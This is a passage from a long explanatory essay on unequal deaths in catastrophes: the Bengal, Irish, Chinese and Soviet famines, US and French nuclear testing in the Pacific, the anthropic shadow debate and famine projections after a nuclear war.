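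This evidence makes a real shortage likely, though its size is uncertain. In February 1943 Bengal's agriculture minister put the harvest at 6.9 million tons and the province's needs at 9.3 million. A leading merchant later estimated a shortage of about 1 million tons. Ó Gráda thinks Bengal could have coped with a shortage of about that size in peacetime, and he blames the famine on the government's failure to divert food from the war effort. If everyone had shared a 1-million-ton shortage equally, each person would have lost about 11% of their usual food. Many Bengalis already ate barely enough, so some would probably still have died, but far fewer than did.

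The deaths were unequal on either account. Daoud (2017), in *Synthesizing the Malthusian and Senian approaches on scarcity*, points out that a total shortage cannot explain why some people starve and others do not. He uses "entitlement" for whatever determines who gets the remaining food. If Sen is right about supply, unequal purchasing power caused the famine. If his critics are right, a poor harvest and a lack of imports caused it, and unequal purchasing power and official priorities determined who would starve. The remedy is partly the same, because Sen also thought the government should have brought in more food. A larger public stock would have discouraged speculation and let the government feed people who had no money.

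### Ireland, China and Ukraine

The Irish famine of the 1840s comes closest to a simple division between rich and poor. A plant disease destroyed much of the potato crop from 1845 onwards, and about a million of Ireland's roughly 8.5 million people died. The families of labourers and very small tenants were most at risk because they lived mainly on potatoes from a rented plot. Larger farmers had grain and livestock to sell. Between 1845 and 1851, the number of holdings of one to five acres fell by about half, while the number above 15 acres rose slightly. Some small farmers had emigrated or been evicted, so the change doesn't measure deaths alone. An 1847 law denied public relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre, which forced families to choose between food and land. Wealth gave less protection against the fevers that accompanied the famine, and these also killed doctors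 and clergymen.

Growing food did not offer the same protection in China's famine of 1959–61, which killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people in the countryside. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that rural death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, which was not true in normal years. They attribute this largely to how the government collected grain. Officials based the amounts on expected harvests, took a larger share from productive regions, and did not adjust enough when harvests fell.

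Such a system can reverse the usual pattern, so that the region with better farmland starves more severely. Suppose two regions each need 100 tons of grain. The government expects the first, which has better farmland, to grow 200 tons and takes 100. It expects the second to grow 110 tons and takes 10. Both harvests are then 20% smaller than expected. The first region grows 160 tons, hands over 100 and keeps 60, while the second grows 88 tons, hands over 10 and keeps 78.

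Poverty still mattered in China, because city residents were generally better off than peasants and received official rations. Among peasants, however, living in a productive region became dangerous, because the state had the first claim on the crop, whereas a rice farmer in Bengal legally owned his.

Death rates in the Soviet famine of 1932–33 also differed by ethnicity. Andrei Markevich, Natalya Naumenko and Nancy Qian compared areas of the Soviet Union and found that, other things being equal, death rates were higher where more of the residents were ethnic Ukrainians. This was also true outside the Ukrainian republic, so the republic's own administration cannot be the whole explanation. By their rough calculation, bias against Ukrainians may account for up to 77% of the famine deaths in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Statistics for whole areas cannot show the motives of the officials who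 took the grain, but differences in wealth or harvests do not easily explain the pattern.

Some famines have spread hardship more equally. Sen accepts that the Dutch famine of 1944 affected the population very widely, but he doubts that every group in a country has ever starved in the same famine. He rejects a story that even the ruler of Delhi could not feed his household during an Indian famine in 1344–45, because that ruler had the means to organise a large relief programme.

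### The droughts of 1876–78

All these famines were regional or national. The nearest thing to a worldwide famine so far followed the droughts of 1876–78, when the rains failed in India, northern China, north-eastern Brazil and parts of Africa within a few years of one another. Estimates of the deaths range from under 20 million to over 50 million, or about 1% to 4% of the people then alive.

Western Europe and North America had no comparable famine, partly because the worst droughts happened elsewhere. Wealth also mattered. Britain could import grain when its own harvests were poor, and merchants kept exporting grain from India while Indians starved. Many of the places hit by drought were also poor, so the global pattern of deaths cannot show how much drought and poverty each contributed.

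Maharatna (1992), in *The Demography of Indian Famines*, notes that droughts set off the major Indian famines of the late nineteenth century, whereas the war largely caused the Bengal famine of 1943–44. He also found that famines became less frequent and less severe after the 1870s, apparently as relief became more generous and effective. Better communications and a more varied economy also seem to have helped. By 1883 India had a Famine Code that required officials to organise relief and public employment once they declared a famine. They never declared one in Bengal in 1943, and the province's governor explained that he did not have enough food to provide the rations the code required.

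### Elections and newspapers

Sen later argued that famines are unlikely in democracies because newspapers report hunger, opponents can protest, and a government that lets people starve may lose the next election. These pressures give ministers a reason to prevent famine even though they seldom go hungry themselves.

In 2002, Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested part of this claim using data from Indian states after independence. According to Ó Gráda, they found that states provided more generous and effective disaster relief where newspapers circulated more widely and politicians were more accountable to voters. This supports the mechanism Sen described, but the study measured relief rather than deaths prevented. It also compared democratic states with one another, so it cannot show how a dictatorship would have responded. States with many newspaper readers may also have differed in other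 ways that helped them respond to disasters.

Bengal in 1943 had some of these institutions: an elected provincial government, an opposition that demanded an official declaration of famine, and newspapers that the British censored but did not silence. News of the October 1942 cyclone took nearly two weeks to reach a senior minister, and the public did not learn the full extent of the damage until January. *The Statesman*, a British-owned Calcutta newspaper, repeated the official line for months and blamed hoarders. In August 1943 it published photographs of the starving, and that month the government accepted responsibility for feeding destitute people in Calcutta. The timing is consistent with Sen's argument, but the crowds of people dying in the streets may have been enough to change the policy.

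The strongest evidence against Sen's claim comes from places where famine occurred despite elected politicians and a fairly free press. Ireland sent about a hundred members to the British Parliament during the 1840s, and newspapers described the starvation in detail. But few Irish people could vote, and most members of Parliament represented constituencies in Britain. China's famine fits Sen's claim better, because no independent newspaper could contradict officials who exaggerated harvests.

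India has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's since independence, despite severe food shortages in Bihar in 1966–67 and a drought in Maharashtra in 1972–73. But the decline that Maharatna describes began under a colonial government that Indians could not vote out, so democracy cannot explain all of it. Elections probably help most when the people at risk can remove the government that controls the food. Bengal's voters could vote out their provincial ministers but not the War Cabinet in London, which controlled the ships.

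## Nuclear testing in the Pacific

The people of the Marshall Islands, in the central Pacific, also could not vote out the government that controlled their islands. American forces captured the islands from Japan in 1944, and the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958. Together the explosions had the force of roughly 100 million tons of TNT. The heaviest radioactive fallout landed on fewer than 250 islanders, but smaller amounts reached most of the world.

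### Why the Marshall Islands

After the Second World War, American commanders wanted to know what an atomic bomb would do to warships. They needed a lagoon where they could anchor target ships, close to air bases and far from the United States but under its control, according to *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* (Makhijani, 2025), a report funded by Greenpeace. Bikini Atoll met all of these conditions. William Blandy, the admiral in charge of the first tests, described what the navy wanted as "a few miserable islands of insignificant economic value". The government chose Bikini in January 1946. A month later, after a Sunday church service, Commodore Ben Wyatt asked the atoll's 167 people to give it up "for the welfare of all men".

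Testing at Bikini went against the military's own safety advice. After the first atomic test, in New Mexico in 1945, the chief radiation safety officer recommended that nobody live within 150 miles of another explosion that size. Rongelap, an inhabited atoll, was about 110 miles from Bikini. In April 1948, after three tests in the islands, the military concluded that the winds and weather over most of the Marshalls made them unsuitable for atomic experiments. Later tests there accounted for more than 99.9% of the total explosive force. The United States also had a legal duty to protect the islanders' health and land from 1947, when the United Nations made it the islands' trustee.

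### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini in a test called Castle Bravo. It was the largest American test ever, about 700 times as powerful as the one in New Mexico. Fallout drifted east over inhabited atolls.

The official explanation is that the wind behaved unexpectedly, but according to a 1982 military history quoted by Makhijani, forecasters reported at the midnight briefing before the test that winds at 20,000 feet were heading for Rongelap. They judged the winds too slow to be a concern, and the commanders went ahead. This is much better evidence of recklessness than of any intention to expose the islanders.

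*Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks in the Marshall Islands*, a 2010 summary by Simon, Bouville and colleagues of research at the US National Cancer Institute, gives the dates when each community left and returned. There were 64 people on Rongelap and another 18 from the same community on nearby Ailinginae. The Americans evacuated them on 3 March, about 51 hours after the explosion, and evacuated the 157 people of Utrik, farther east, at about 67 hours. Utrik's people went home in June 1954, and Rongelap's in June 1957.

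Twenty-eight American weather observers were on Rongerik, another atoll in the path of the fallout. Makhijani, following a 1997 medical account, says they left about a day before the people of Rongelap. Simon and colleagues date both evacuations to 3 March, so it is unclear whether the Americans left first.

Children on Rongelap played in the fallout, which looked like snow. Two-thirds of the people there felt sick for two days, about a tenth vomited and had diarrhoea, and more than a quarter had burning or itching skin. Doctors later found many thyroid tumours and one fatal case of leukaemia in the exposed group. The Americans didn't evacuate Ailuk, where about 400 people lived, although over the whole testing period adults there received nearly half as much external radiation as those from Utrik.

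American scientists also saw the islanders as a source of data. According to minutes quoted by Makhijani, an Atomic Energy Commission advisory committee met in 1956 and discussed measuring radioactivity in the urine of people living on contaminated Utrik. One speaker said that the islanders did not live as "civilized people" did but that "these people are more like to us than the mice".

### Reconstructing the doses

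In 2004 a US Senate committee asked the National Cancer Institute how many cancers the tests would cause. The institute had to estimate the radiation doses and calculate the number of cancers from them, because the Marshall Islands had no reliable cancer records and a cancer caused by radiation usually looks like any other.

For the 2010 studies, Simon and colleagues first estimated how much fallout had landed on each atoll. They combined radiation readings from the 1950s with soil measurements of caesium-137, a long-lived radioactive substance, and concluded that 20 of the tests had left measurable fallout beyond the test sites. To find the dose from radiation outside the body, they estimated the outdoor radiation level 12 hours after each test, calculated how it faded, and added up the exposure for as long as each community stayed.

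The dose from swallowed fallout was harder to estimate. The best evidence was urine collected about two weeks after Bravo from adults who had been on Rongelap, Ailinginae and Rongerik. It showed how much radioactive iodine they had taken in. For every other atoll, the team assumed the same ratio of fallout swallowed to fallout on the ground. Finally, they multiplied the doses by known cancer risks, mainly from studies of survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs.

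The table gives doses in milligrays, a measure of the radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. The first two rows use the doses for Majuro and Kwajalein, the most populous atolls in their groups.

| Group | External dose, adults | Total thyroid dose, adults | Share of all cancers due to fallout (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern atolls | 9.8 | 33 | 0.76% (0.16–1.8%) |
| Middle atolls | 22 | 89 | 2.2% (0.50–4.8%) |
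| Utrik | 130 | 890 | 10% (2.4–22%) |
| Rongelap and Ailinginae | 1,600 | 9,200 | 55% (28–69%) |

Infants on Rongelap had thyroid doses of up to 23,000 milligrays, because a small gland concentrates the same iodine into less tissue.

Simon and colleagues projected that fallout would cause about 170 cancers among the 24,783 Marshallese alive at some time between 1948 and 1970, in addition to about 10,600 that would have occurred anyway. That is 1.6% of all their cancers, with a range of 0.41% to 3.4%, or roughly 45 to 370 cases. About 65 of the 170 had yet to appear in 2009.

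If fallout causes 55% of the Rongelap community's cancers, the community has about 2.2 times as many as it would otherwise have had. In the southern atolls, the increase was less than 1%. Relative to the normal cancer rate, the extra risk was therefore about 160 times as large on Rongelap as in the south. But nearly three-quarters of the population lived in the south, so the slight risk there still accounts for about 60 of the 170 extra cancers, or about a third, by a rough calculation from these shares.

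The estimates for the south are also the least certain. For adults on Majuro, the 90% range for the thyroid dose from swallowed fallout is 1.5 to 110 milligrays.

### Higher estimates and objections

In its first answer to the Senate, *Estimation of the Baseline Number of Cancers Among Marshallese* (2004), the National Cancer Institute had projected 530 extra cancers among about 14,000 people, an increase of about 9%. The institute had little time for detailed modelling and chose assumptions to avoid underestimating the harm. One result was a projection of 148 radiation-related cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and Ailinginae, more than one each, and the institute warned that its thyroid and colon cancer figures for this group were a "crude upper limit". The 2010 studies used much more of the surviving data and cut the projected extra thyroid cancers from 262 to about 50 and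 extra colon cancers from 157 to about 17.

Makhijani objects that the revised doses are too low. In 1985 Brookhaven National Laboratory, another US government research body, put the average thyroid dose on Utrik at 1,650 milligrays, more than twice the 2010 figure of 760 for adults' internal dose. An independent consultancy, Sanford Cohen & Associates, estimated 27,000 milligrays for adults there. One of its consultants told Congress in 2005 that government scientists had ignored radiation from the passing cloud and from fallout on people's skin and clothes.

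That criticism came before the 2010 studies, which counted external radiation from the moment the fallout arrived but still left out doses to the skin. The consultants' figure for Utrik is about three times the 2010 estimate for Rongelap, which was much closer to the explosion, so it can be right only if the Rongelap estimate is also far too low. That is possible, since government scientists have derived very different doses from the same urine samples. The 2010 estimate is still the better guide because it draws on more measurements, but the true number of cancers could be well above 170.

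Some of Makhijani's comparisons need correcting. He says that 170 extra cancers would be equivalent to 2 million in the American population of the 1950s, but he divides the 170 by the roughly 14,000 Marshallese alive at the time, and the 2010 projection covers nearly 25,000 people. Using the larger population gives a little over 1 million, which is still very large. He also says that people on some officially "low exposure" atolls received higher thyroid doses than the evacuees from Pripyat, the town beside Chernobyl. That comparison relies on the institute's 2004 dose estimates, most of which it later reduced.

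His complaint that researchers neglected harm to pregnancies is stronger. Marshallese women have described miscarriages, stillbirths and babies born with severe deformities. In a survey by the anthropologist Glenn Alcalay, the number of miscarriages and stillbirths per woman rose from about 0.07 before 1951 to 1.05 from 1952 onwards on Rongelap, from 0.06 to 0.83 on Ailuk, and from 0.07 to 0.52 on Jaluit in the south. The increase was largest where the fallout was heaviest, as expected if radiation was responsible. But the survey relied partly on women's memories of events decades earlier, and the figures do not show how many pregnancies the women had in each period. Makhijani says that a definite conclusion would require a proper study, and no one has carried one out. The cancer projections do not include any of this possible harm.

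Direct evidence on cancer is almost as scarce. *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing* (Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2007) reports that screening 3,709 Marshallese born before Bravo, about 60% of those still alive, found 30 thyroid cancers. We cannot tell from that number alone how many cases the fallout caused, because thyroid cancer seems to be common among Pacific islanders anyway, and screening finds tumours that doctors would otherwise have missed.

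### Land, food and exile

The people of Bikini went hungry before any fallout reached them. In March 1946 the navy took them to Rongerik, a smaller, uninhabited atoll, and left them enough food for a few weeks. The coconut trees there bore little fruit, and many of the fish were poisonous. Within two months the Bikinians were asking to go home. In 1947 a fire destroyed many of the coconut trees and made the hunger worse.

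The navy then agreed to move the Bikinians to Ujelang, and Bikinian men began building houses there. But in December 1947 the United States decided to use Enewetak as a second test site and gave Ujelang to the people of Enewetak instead. The Bikinians went to Kwajalein, and in 1948 to Kili, an island without a lagoon. They had been known throughout the Marshalls as canoe builders and sailors, and now had no sheltered water to fish or sail in. Ujelang was little better for the people of Enewetak. It had a quarter of Enewetak's land and a lagoon 6% as large, and supply ships came about once every six months.

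In 1969 a committee of the Atomic Energy Commission decided that Bikini was safe to live on, and some families returned in the 1970s. Caesium from local food built up in their bodies. Officials advised them to eat no more than one coconut a day, and the families later left again. The people of Rongelap stayed on their atoll until 1985, when they decided that it was too dangerous and asked Greenpeace to move them. The American government did not approve the move or help with it. Many now live on Ebeye, a crowded island next to an American missile-testing base, where one Rongelap woman told an interviewer that "Food is hard when you don't live on your own land."

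Some of Enewetak's people went home in 1980, after a partial clean-up. Workers had put the most contaminated waste into an unlined bomb crater on Runit Island and covered it with a concrete dome, which has since cracked. The dome holds about a quarter of a kilogram of plutonium, and the lagoon holds an estimated 30 kilograms. A collapse would therefore add little to the plutonium in the lagoon. The lagoon itself is the greater problem because nobody can clean it up.

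Cancer projections include none of these losses. The Bikinians lost their homeland, but by projected cancers they were among the least affected people in the country, because they were far to the south when Bravo exploded.

### Compensation awarded and paid

In 1986 the United States and the newly independent Marshall Islands agreed to settle all past, present and future claims from the tests. The United States paid $150 million into a fund, and a Nuclear Claims Tribunal in the islands decided who should receive compensation. Briscoe (2025) reports that the tribunal awarded more than $91 million for personal injuries and $2.3 billion for property damage. The tribunal awarded $563 million for Bikini alone, nearly four times the original fund.

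The fund ran out of money in 2009. According to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*, more than $23 million of the injury awards and $2.2 billion of the property awards were still unpaid. Injured people had received about three-quarters of what the tribunal awarded them, and landowners almost nothing. The United States has also spent money on medical care and clean-up beyond the $150 million fund. But RNZ's *nuclear claims tribunal awards compensation to marshalls atoll* reports that American officials have described the 1986 settlement as full and final. The Marshall Islands petitioned Congress for more money, arguing that circumstances had changed. The American government replied that it had no legal duty to pay more, and Congress had not acted on the petition as of 2022.

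The United States and the Marshall Islands renewed their Compact of Free Association in 2024. Under it, the United States provides aid and has military access to the islands, while Marshallese citizens may live and work in America. The renewed compact still limits the US Department of Energy's cancer screening and treatment to people directly exposed to Bravo's fallout on Rongelap and Utrik. If the 2010 projections are right, well over half of the extra cancers occur among people outside this programme. The Marshall Islands has no cancer treatment centre of its own.

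In October 2026 the UN human rights office told the Human Rights Council that no claimant had received full compensation, according to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026). The office asked the United States to release classified records of the tests and of people's radiation exposure. The Marshallese delegation said that the people of Bikini and Rongelap were still displaced. The United States, which had left the council the year before, did not take part. PINA's *Pacific backs Marshall Islands nuclear justice push* (2026) reports that the council adopted a resolution without a vote a week later. The resolution requests further UN technical help for the Marshall Islands but does not oblige the United States to pay anything.

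### French Polynesia

France exploded 41 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1974. In 2006 its Atomic Energy Commission published dose estimates for the six tests it considered most important. Sébastien Philippe and two co-authors re-examined those estimates in 2022, using declassified records and a model of how the fallout spread. They concluded that the highest doses could have been two to ten times the official figures, and that about 110,000 people, or 90% of French Polynesia's population, could have received more than 1 millisievert in a year. The sievert is a unit of radiation dose, adjusted for the harm the radiation does. Most people receive more than 1 millisievert from natural sources each year.

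That threshold mattered because of French compensation law. A 2010 law allowed people with certain cancers to claim compensation if they had been in the affected area during the tests, but officials rejected nearly all the early applications. Parliament loosened the rules in 2017, but in 2018 it let officials refuse anyone whose dose had stayed below 1 millisievert a year. Officials could therefore deny a sick person compensation because their dose had been underestimated.

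Higher doses do not necessarily mean many more cancers. Radiation experts commonly assume that each sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. At that rate, if 110,000 people each received 1 millisievert, about six would die of cancer as a result. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* used fallout levels that researchers had revised upwards, and compared 395 people with thyroid cancer with 555 without it. It found no clear link between dose and cancer. A study of that size could easily miss a small effect, but it makes a large one unlikely. The paper estimated that the tests accounted for 2.3% of the lifetime risk of thyroid cancer. The equivalent figure for the Marshall Islands is about 21%.

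### Fallout across the world

The countries that tested nuclear weapons also contaminated themselves. A very large explosion carries debris into the stratosphere, where winds spread it around the world for months or years before it comes down. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that about three-quarters of the long-lived fallout from all countries' tests landed in the northern hemisphere. It was heaviest in the middle latitudes, which include much of the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union.

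Bravo and the five tests that followed that spring left patches of heavier fallout as far away as Mexico City and Colombo. Bravo's fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and a crew member died seven months later. In 1954 Japanese inspectors found contaminated tuna on 683 boats.

The US government also exposed its own citizens to fallout, some of them at thyroid doses comparable with those in the Marshalls. Tests in Nevada gave residents of four counties in Idaho and one in Montana average doses of 120 to 160 milligrays. The 2010 studies estimated an average of 124 milligrays for Marshallese adults. The comparison is imperfect because the Marshallese figure leaves out children, whose doses were higher, and because those five counties were the worst affected of about 3,000 in the United States.

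Makhijani cites an estimate that fallout from all atmospheric tests would cause 430,000 cancer deaths worldwide from doses received up to 2000. His institute and an international doctors' group published it in 1991. Tests in the Marshall Islands produced about a quarter of the relevant radioactivity, so he attributes roughly 100,000 of the deaths to them. If both this figure and the 2010 projection are about right, more than 99% of the people who died of cancer because of these tests lived outside the Marshall Islands.

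The basic calculation behind such estimates is simple:

Extra deaths = number of people × average dose × risk of death per unit of dose

If 3 billion people each received 1 millisievert, a risk of 5% per sievert would imply 150,000 deaths. This formula assumes that even a tiny dose carries a proportionate risk. Studies of bomb survivors support this reasonably well at higher doses, but no study could detect such a small increase among the far larger number of ordinary cancer deaths. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which sets the standards most countries follow, advises against predicting deaths by adding up very small doses across very large populations. The true toll could be far below 430,000, or somewhat above it. The dose estimates also assume that fallout came down evenly at each latitude, but around 10 degrees north, deposits from the 1954 tests varied about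 a hundredfold. The estimates therefore cannot show how the deaths were divided between rich and poor countries.

The risk to individuals was nevertheless very unequal. 100,000 deaths among the roughly 3 billion people alive in 1960 would be one for every 30,000 people. The 2010 projections for Rongelap and Ailinginae imply roughly one extra cancer for every two people exposed. Not every cancer is fatal, but the islanders' risk of dying from the tests was still thousands of times the world average. Most of the deaths probably occurred elsewhere only because the rest of the world had so many more people.

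Power also affected whose objections stopped the testing. In 1954, after Bravo, Marshallese leaders petitioned the United Nations for an immediate end to the tests, but they continued until 1958 (UN Human Rights Council, 2022). In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, partly because people in their own countries and elsewhere were alarmed by radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth. France did not sign the treaty and exploded its first bomb in Polynesia in 1966.

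## What the cases share, and whether the pattern would hold in a larger disaster

Harm was unequal in all four cases, but the gap varied greatly. In Kristiania in 1918, the deprived class died of influenza at about one and a half times the rate of the advantaged class. On Rongelap, a person's risk of dying from nuclear tests was thousands of times the world average. The table compares the cases at the four steps where inequality can arise.

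| | 1918 influenza | COVID-19 | Bengal famine | Pacific nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Often similar for rich and poor, but some islands kept the virus out | Probably highest among manual workers and crowded households | Highest among families that bought their rice instead of growing it | Heaviest fallout on a few atolls downwind |
| Vulnerability | Higher in poor countries and among frail people | Rose steeply with age | Highest among people with no land or savings | Highest among infants, whose thyroids received larger doses |
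| Countermeasures | Quarantine and nursing, but no effective medicine | Vaccines, which rich countries received first | Rations, which went largely to workers in Calcutta | Evacuation after two days or more, and only from some atolls |
| Power over decisions | Governors and port officials decided whether to hold ships | Rich governments bought doses early, and India stopped exports | London controlled the ships that could carry grain | Distant governments chose the test sites |

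People far from the danger usually controlled the main countermeasure. The War Cabinet had ships that could have carried grain to Bengal, rich governments held most of the early vaccine contracts, and American commanders decided which atolls to evacuate. They tended to look after the people they answered to or needed, such as their own citizens or the workers in Calcutta's war industries. American Samoa was an exception, since the US Navy protected islanders who had no say in its decisions. Samoans had little power in either American or Western Samoa, so powerlessness alone cannot explain who died, but it made their survival depend on the competence of officials they could not remove.

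Wealth helped most when money could buy effective protection and there wasn't enough of it for everyone, as with rice in Bengal and vaccines in 2021. Money could buy little of use against influenza in 1918, and the gap between classes within cities was fairly small.

Income was a poor guide to death rates where age, isolation or politics mattered more. COVID-19 killed a larger share of people in rich countries than in the poorest ones, mainly because rich countries had more old people. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 documents on which places would best withstand a global catastrophe, reports that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people during the pandemic, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. Yet they were generally less well prepared by the usual measures of health security. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer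 deaths per 100,000 than normal in 2020 and 2021, while other places had 166.5 more.

Some of the successful islands, such as New Zealand, were also rich and well governed, so these figures do not measure the effect of isolation alone. An island also needs a government willing to close the border, as the two Samoas showed. Longer border closures were associated with fewer COVID-19 deaths on islands but not elsewhere.

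Politics could even put economically advantaged people at greater risk. Peasants in China's most productive farming regions starved at higher rates because the state took more of their grain, and many white Americans refused a vaccine they could easily have had. Jehn and colleagues also found that non-island countries and territories with less income inequality had fewer excess deaths from COVID-19. This is only a correlation, and trust in government or better public services may partly explain it.

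### How the gap changes as more people die

None of these cases killed more than about 5% of the world's population, so they cannot show directly what would happen at 50% or 99%. Some of the change is a matter of arithmetic. Imagine a world of rich and poor people in which the poor always have four times the odds of dying. If half of the rich die, their odds are one to one, or one death for each survivor. The odds for the poor are then four to one, which means that 80% of them die. More generally, if p is the death rate among the rich:

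Death rate among the poor = 4p ÷ (1 + 3p)

| Rich who die | Poor who die | Poor death rate ÷ rich death rate | Rich survival rate ÷ poor survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 3.88 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 30.8% | 3.08 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.60 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 1.08 | 3.70 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 1.01 | 3.97 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | No survivors to compare |

As the disaster gets worse, the ratio of the poor's death rate to the rich's falls towards 1, and the ratio of the rich's survival rate to the poor's rises towards 4. The product of the two ratios is always 4. The gap in percentage points is widest when a third of the rich and two-thirds of the poor die.

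Suppose the world had 4 billion rich people and 4 billion poor people, and a disaster killed 99% of the rich and about 99.75% of the poor. About 40 million rich people and 10 million poor people would survive. Most of the survivors would be rich, and they would presumably own or control most of what was left.

At extinction neither comparison applies, because everyone has died and the ratio of survival rates would be zero divided by zero. But in this example survival is most unequal just before the last people die, rather than becoming gradually more equal as the disaster approaches extinction. Still, a 99% risk of death and a 99.7% risk are nearly the same to someone deciding in advance how much to fear the disaster.

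Real odds ratios may not stay constant. They could fall if the things that protect the rich stop working, such as when hospitals are full or shops are empty. They could also rise. Suppose 1% of the rich own shelters that work, none of the poor do, and everyone outside a shelter dies. The death rates would be 99% and 100%, almost the same as in the table, but every survivor would be rich.

Evidence from very deadly events is scarce. Frail people were more likely than others to die in London's Black Death, but the comparable estimate for the 1918 flu is too imprecise to show whether frailty mattered less in the Black Death, the deadlier of the two.

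### Disasters that nobody survived to record

The record of past catastrophes cannot include one that killed everyone, because no one would have been left to study it. Similarly, the survey of Bengal's villages may have missed families that had died out.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people underestimate how often the most destructive events happen, because only survivors can look back. To adapt their example, suppose 200 inhabited planets each have an even chance of a huge volcanic eruption in some long period, and life has a one-in-ten chance of surviving an eruption. About 100 planets have no eruption, and ten of the other 100 survive theirs. Of the 110 planets that still have life, only one in 11 has had an eruption, although the true chance was one in two, or 5.5 times as high.

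*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), a forerunner of that paper, proposed an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" to measure the error. The error grows without limit as survival becomes less likely. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues wrote that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this reasoning neglects the evidence that life on Earth has lasted a long time, which is much more likely if deadly eruptions are rare. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet find one eruption in 11 periods and want to know whether the true rate is one in two or one in 11. Given that they survived, this history is about four times as likely at the higher rate. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Together, the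 evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. They would have got exactly the same answer by counting eruptions and ignoring survival.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth and could have watched life on Earth end. The Martian and a human geologist have the same information about past eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate. Thomas thinks it makes no difference that the geologist could not have observed a fatal eruption, because what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have.

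An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes a similar argument with Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives and must play again. Keeping the same gun gives about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while switching gives about 0.1%. A player who learned nothing from surviving would have no reason to prefer either gun.

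A commenter objected that people can only observe histories they survived, so they must calculate as though survival were given. The commenter later withdrew this argument. The post allows one way to defend the anthropic shadow, which requires that there be a great many inhabited planets and that people think of themselves as a random sample of only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. The post rejects this as arbitrary because a wider choice of observers gives a different answer.

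The same dispute affects estimates of natural extinction risk. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times as likely if the annual risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million as if it is 7 in 100,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worried in 2019 that this comparison could mislead, because a species may need a very long time to develop before it can study its own past. Thomas answers that people learned about this long development from geology and biology, and that a species' survival through it is evidence of a low risk.

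Thomas's argument is the more convincing one for hazards such as eruptions, whose frequency changes little over time. But a long record of surviving volcanoes is not evidence about a technology that did not exist for most of that record. The dispute is also about how often such disasters happen, and the record has a separate gap about who dies in them. Even a perfect estimate of how often eruptions occur would not show whether the rich would outlive the poor in one that killed 99% of people. For death rates well above those of the Black Death, the only evidence comes from models.

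### Projected famine after a nuclear war

The best quantified projection of deaths in the billions comes from a 2022 study of hunger after a nuclear war, published in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and nine co-authors. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. The team simulated six wars, producing 5 million to 150 million tonnes of soot.

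The researchers fed the results of a climate model into a model of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat) and a model of sea fishing. They assumed that other crops would fail as badly as these four, and estimated livestock production from the loss of pasture and feed. They calculated how much food each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten all the stored food. In the worst scenario, crops would provide about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war.

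The death toll depends heavily on two assumptions. The team assumed that all international food trade would stop, because exporting countries would keep what they grew. For the figures below, they also assumed that people would eat half of the grain that normally feeds livestock. Each government would then give as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day and everyone else nothing.

| Soot (million tonnes) | War | People the bombs kill | People without food after two years | Share of the world's people without food |
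|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | India and Pakistan | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | India and Pakistan | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | India and Pakistan | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | India and Pakistan | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | United States, its allies and Russia | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

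The shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010. In the worst scenario, hunger would kill about 15 times as many people as the bombs, and most countries would have less than a quarter of their people left by the end of the second year.

Much of this famine results from the assumption that food trade stops. The team estimates that stopping all food trade in 2010 would have left about 5% of the world's people without enough food even without a war. With up to 47 million tonnes of soot, there would still be enough food for everyone if the world shared it equally, wasted none at home and gave people all the crops that now feed livestock. The 2.5 billion deaths in the 47-million-tonne scenario would therefore resemble Sen's account of Bengal, in which people starve because they cannot obtain food that exists. Only the 150-million-tonne war would leave too little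 food to feed everyone, however people shared it.

The largest losses would be in the north. This table gives the change in food calories in the second year compared with 2010, on the same assumptions about trade and livestock:

| Country | 5 million tonnes | 37 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +70.8% | −60.4% | −99.1% |
| France | +58.8% | +16.3% | −99.0% |
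| United Kingdom | +30.7% | −50.7% | −94.4% |
| Russia | +25.3% | −88.0% | −99.0% |
| China | −2.1% | −75.2% | −99.6% |
| India | −1.4% | −4.7% | −65.0% |
| Pakistan | −1.4% | −11.9% | −83.6% |
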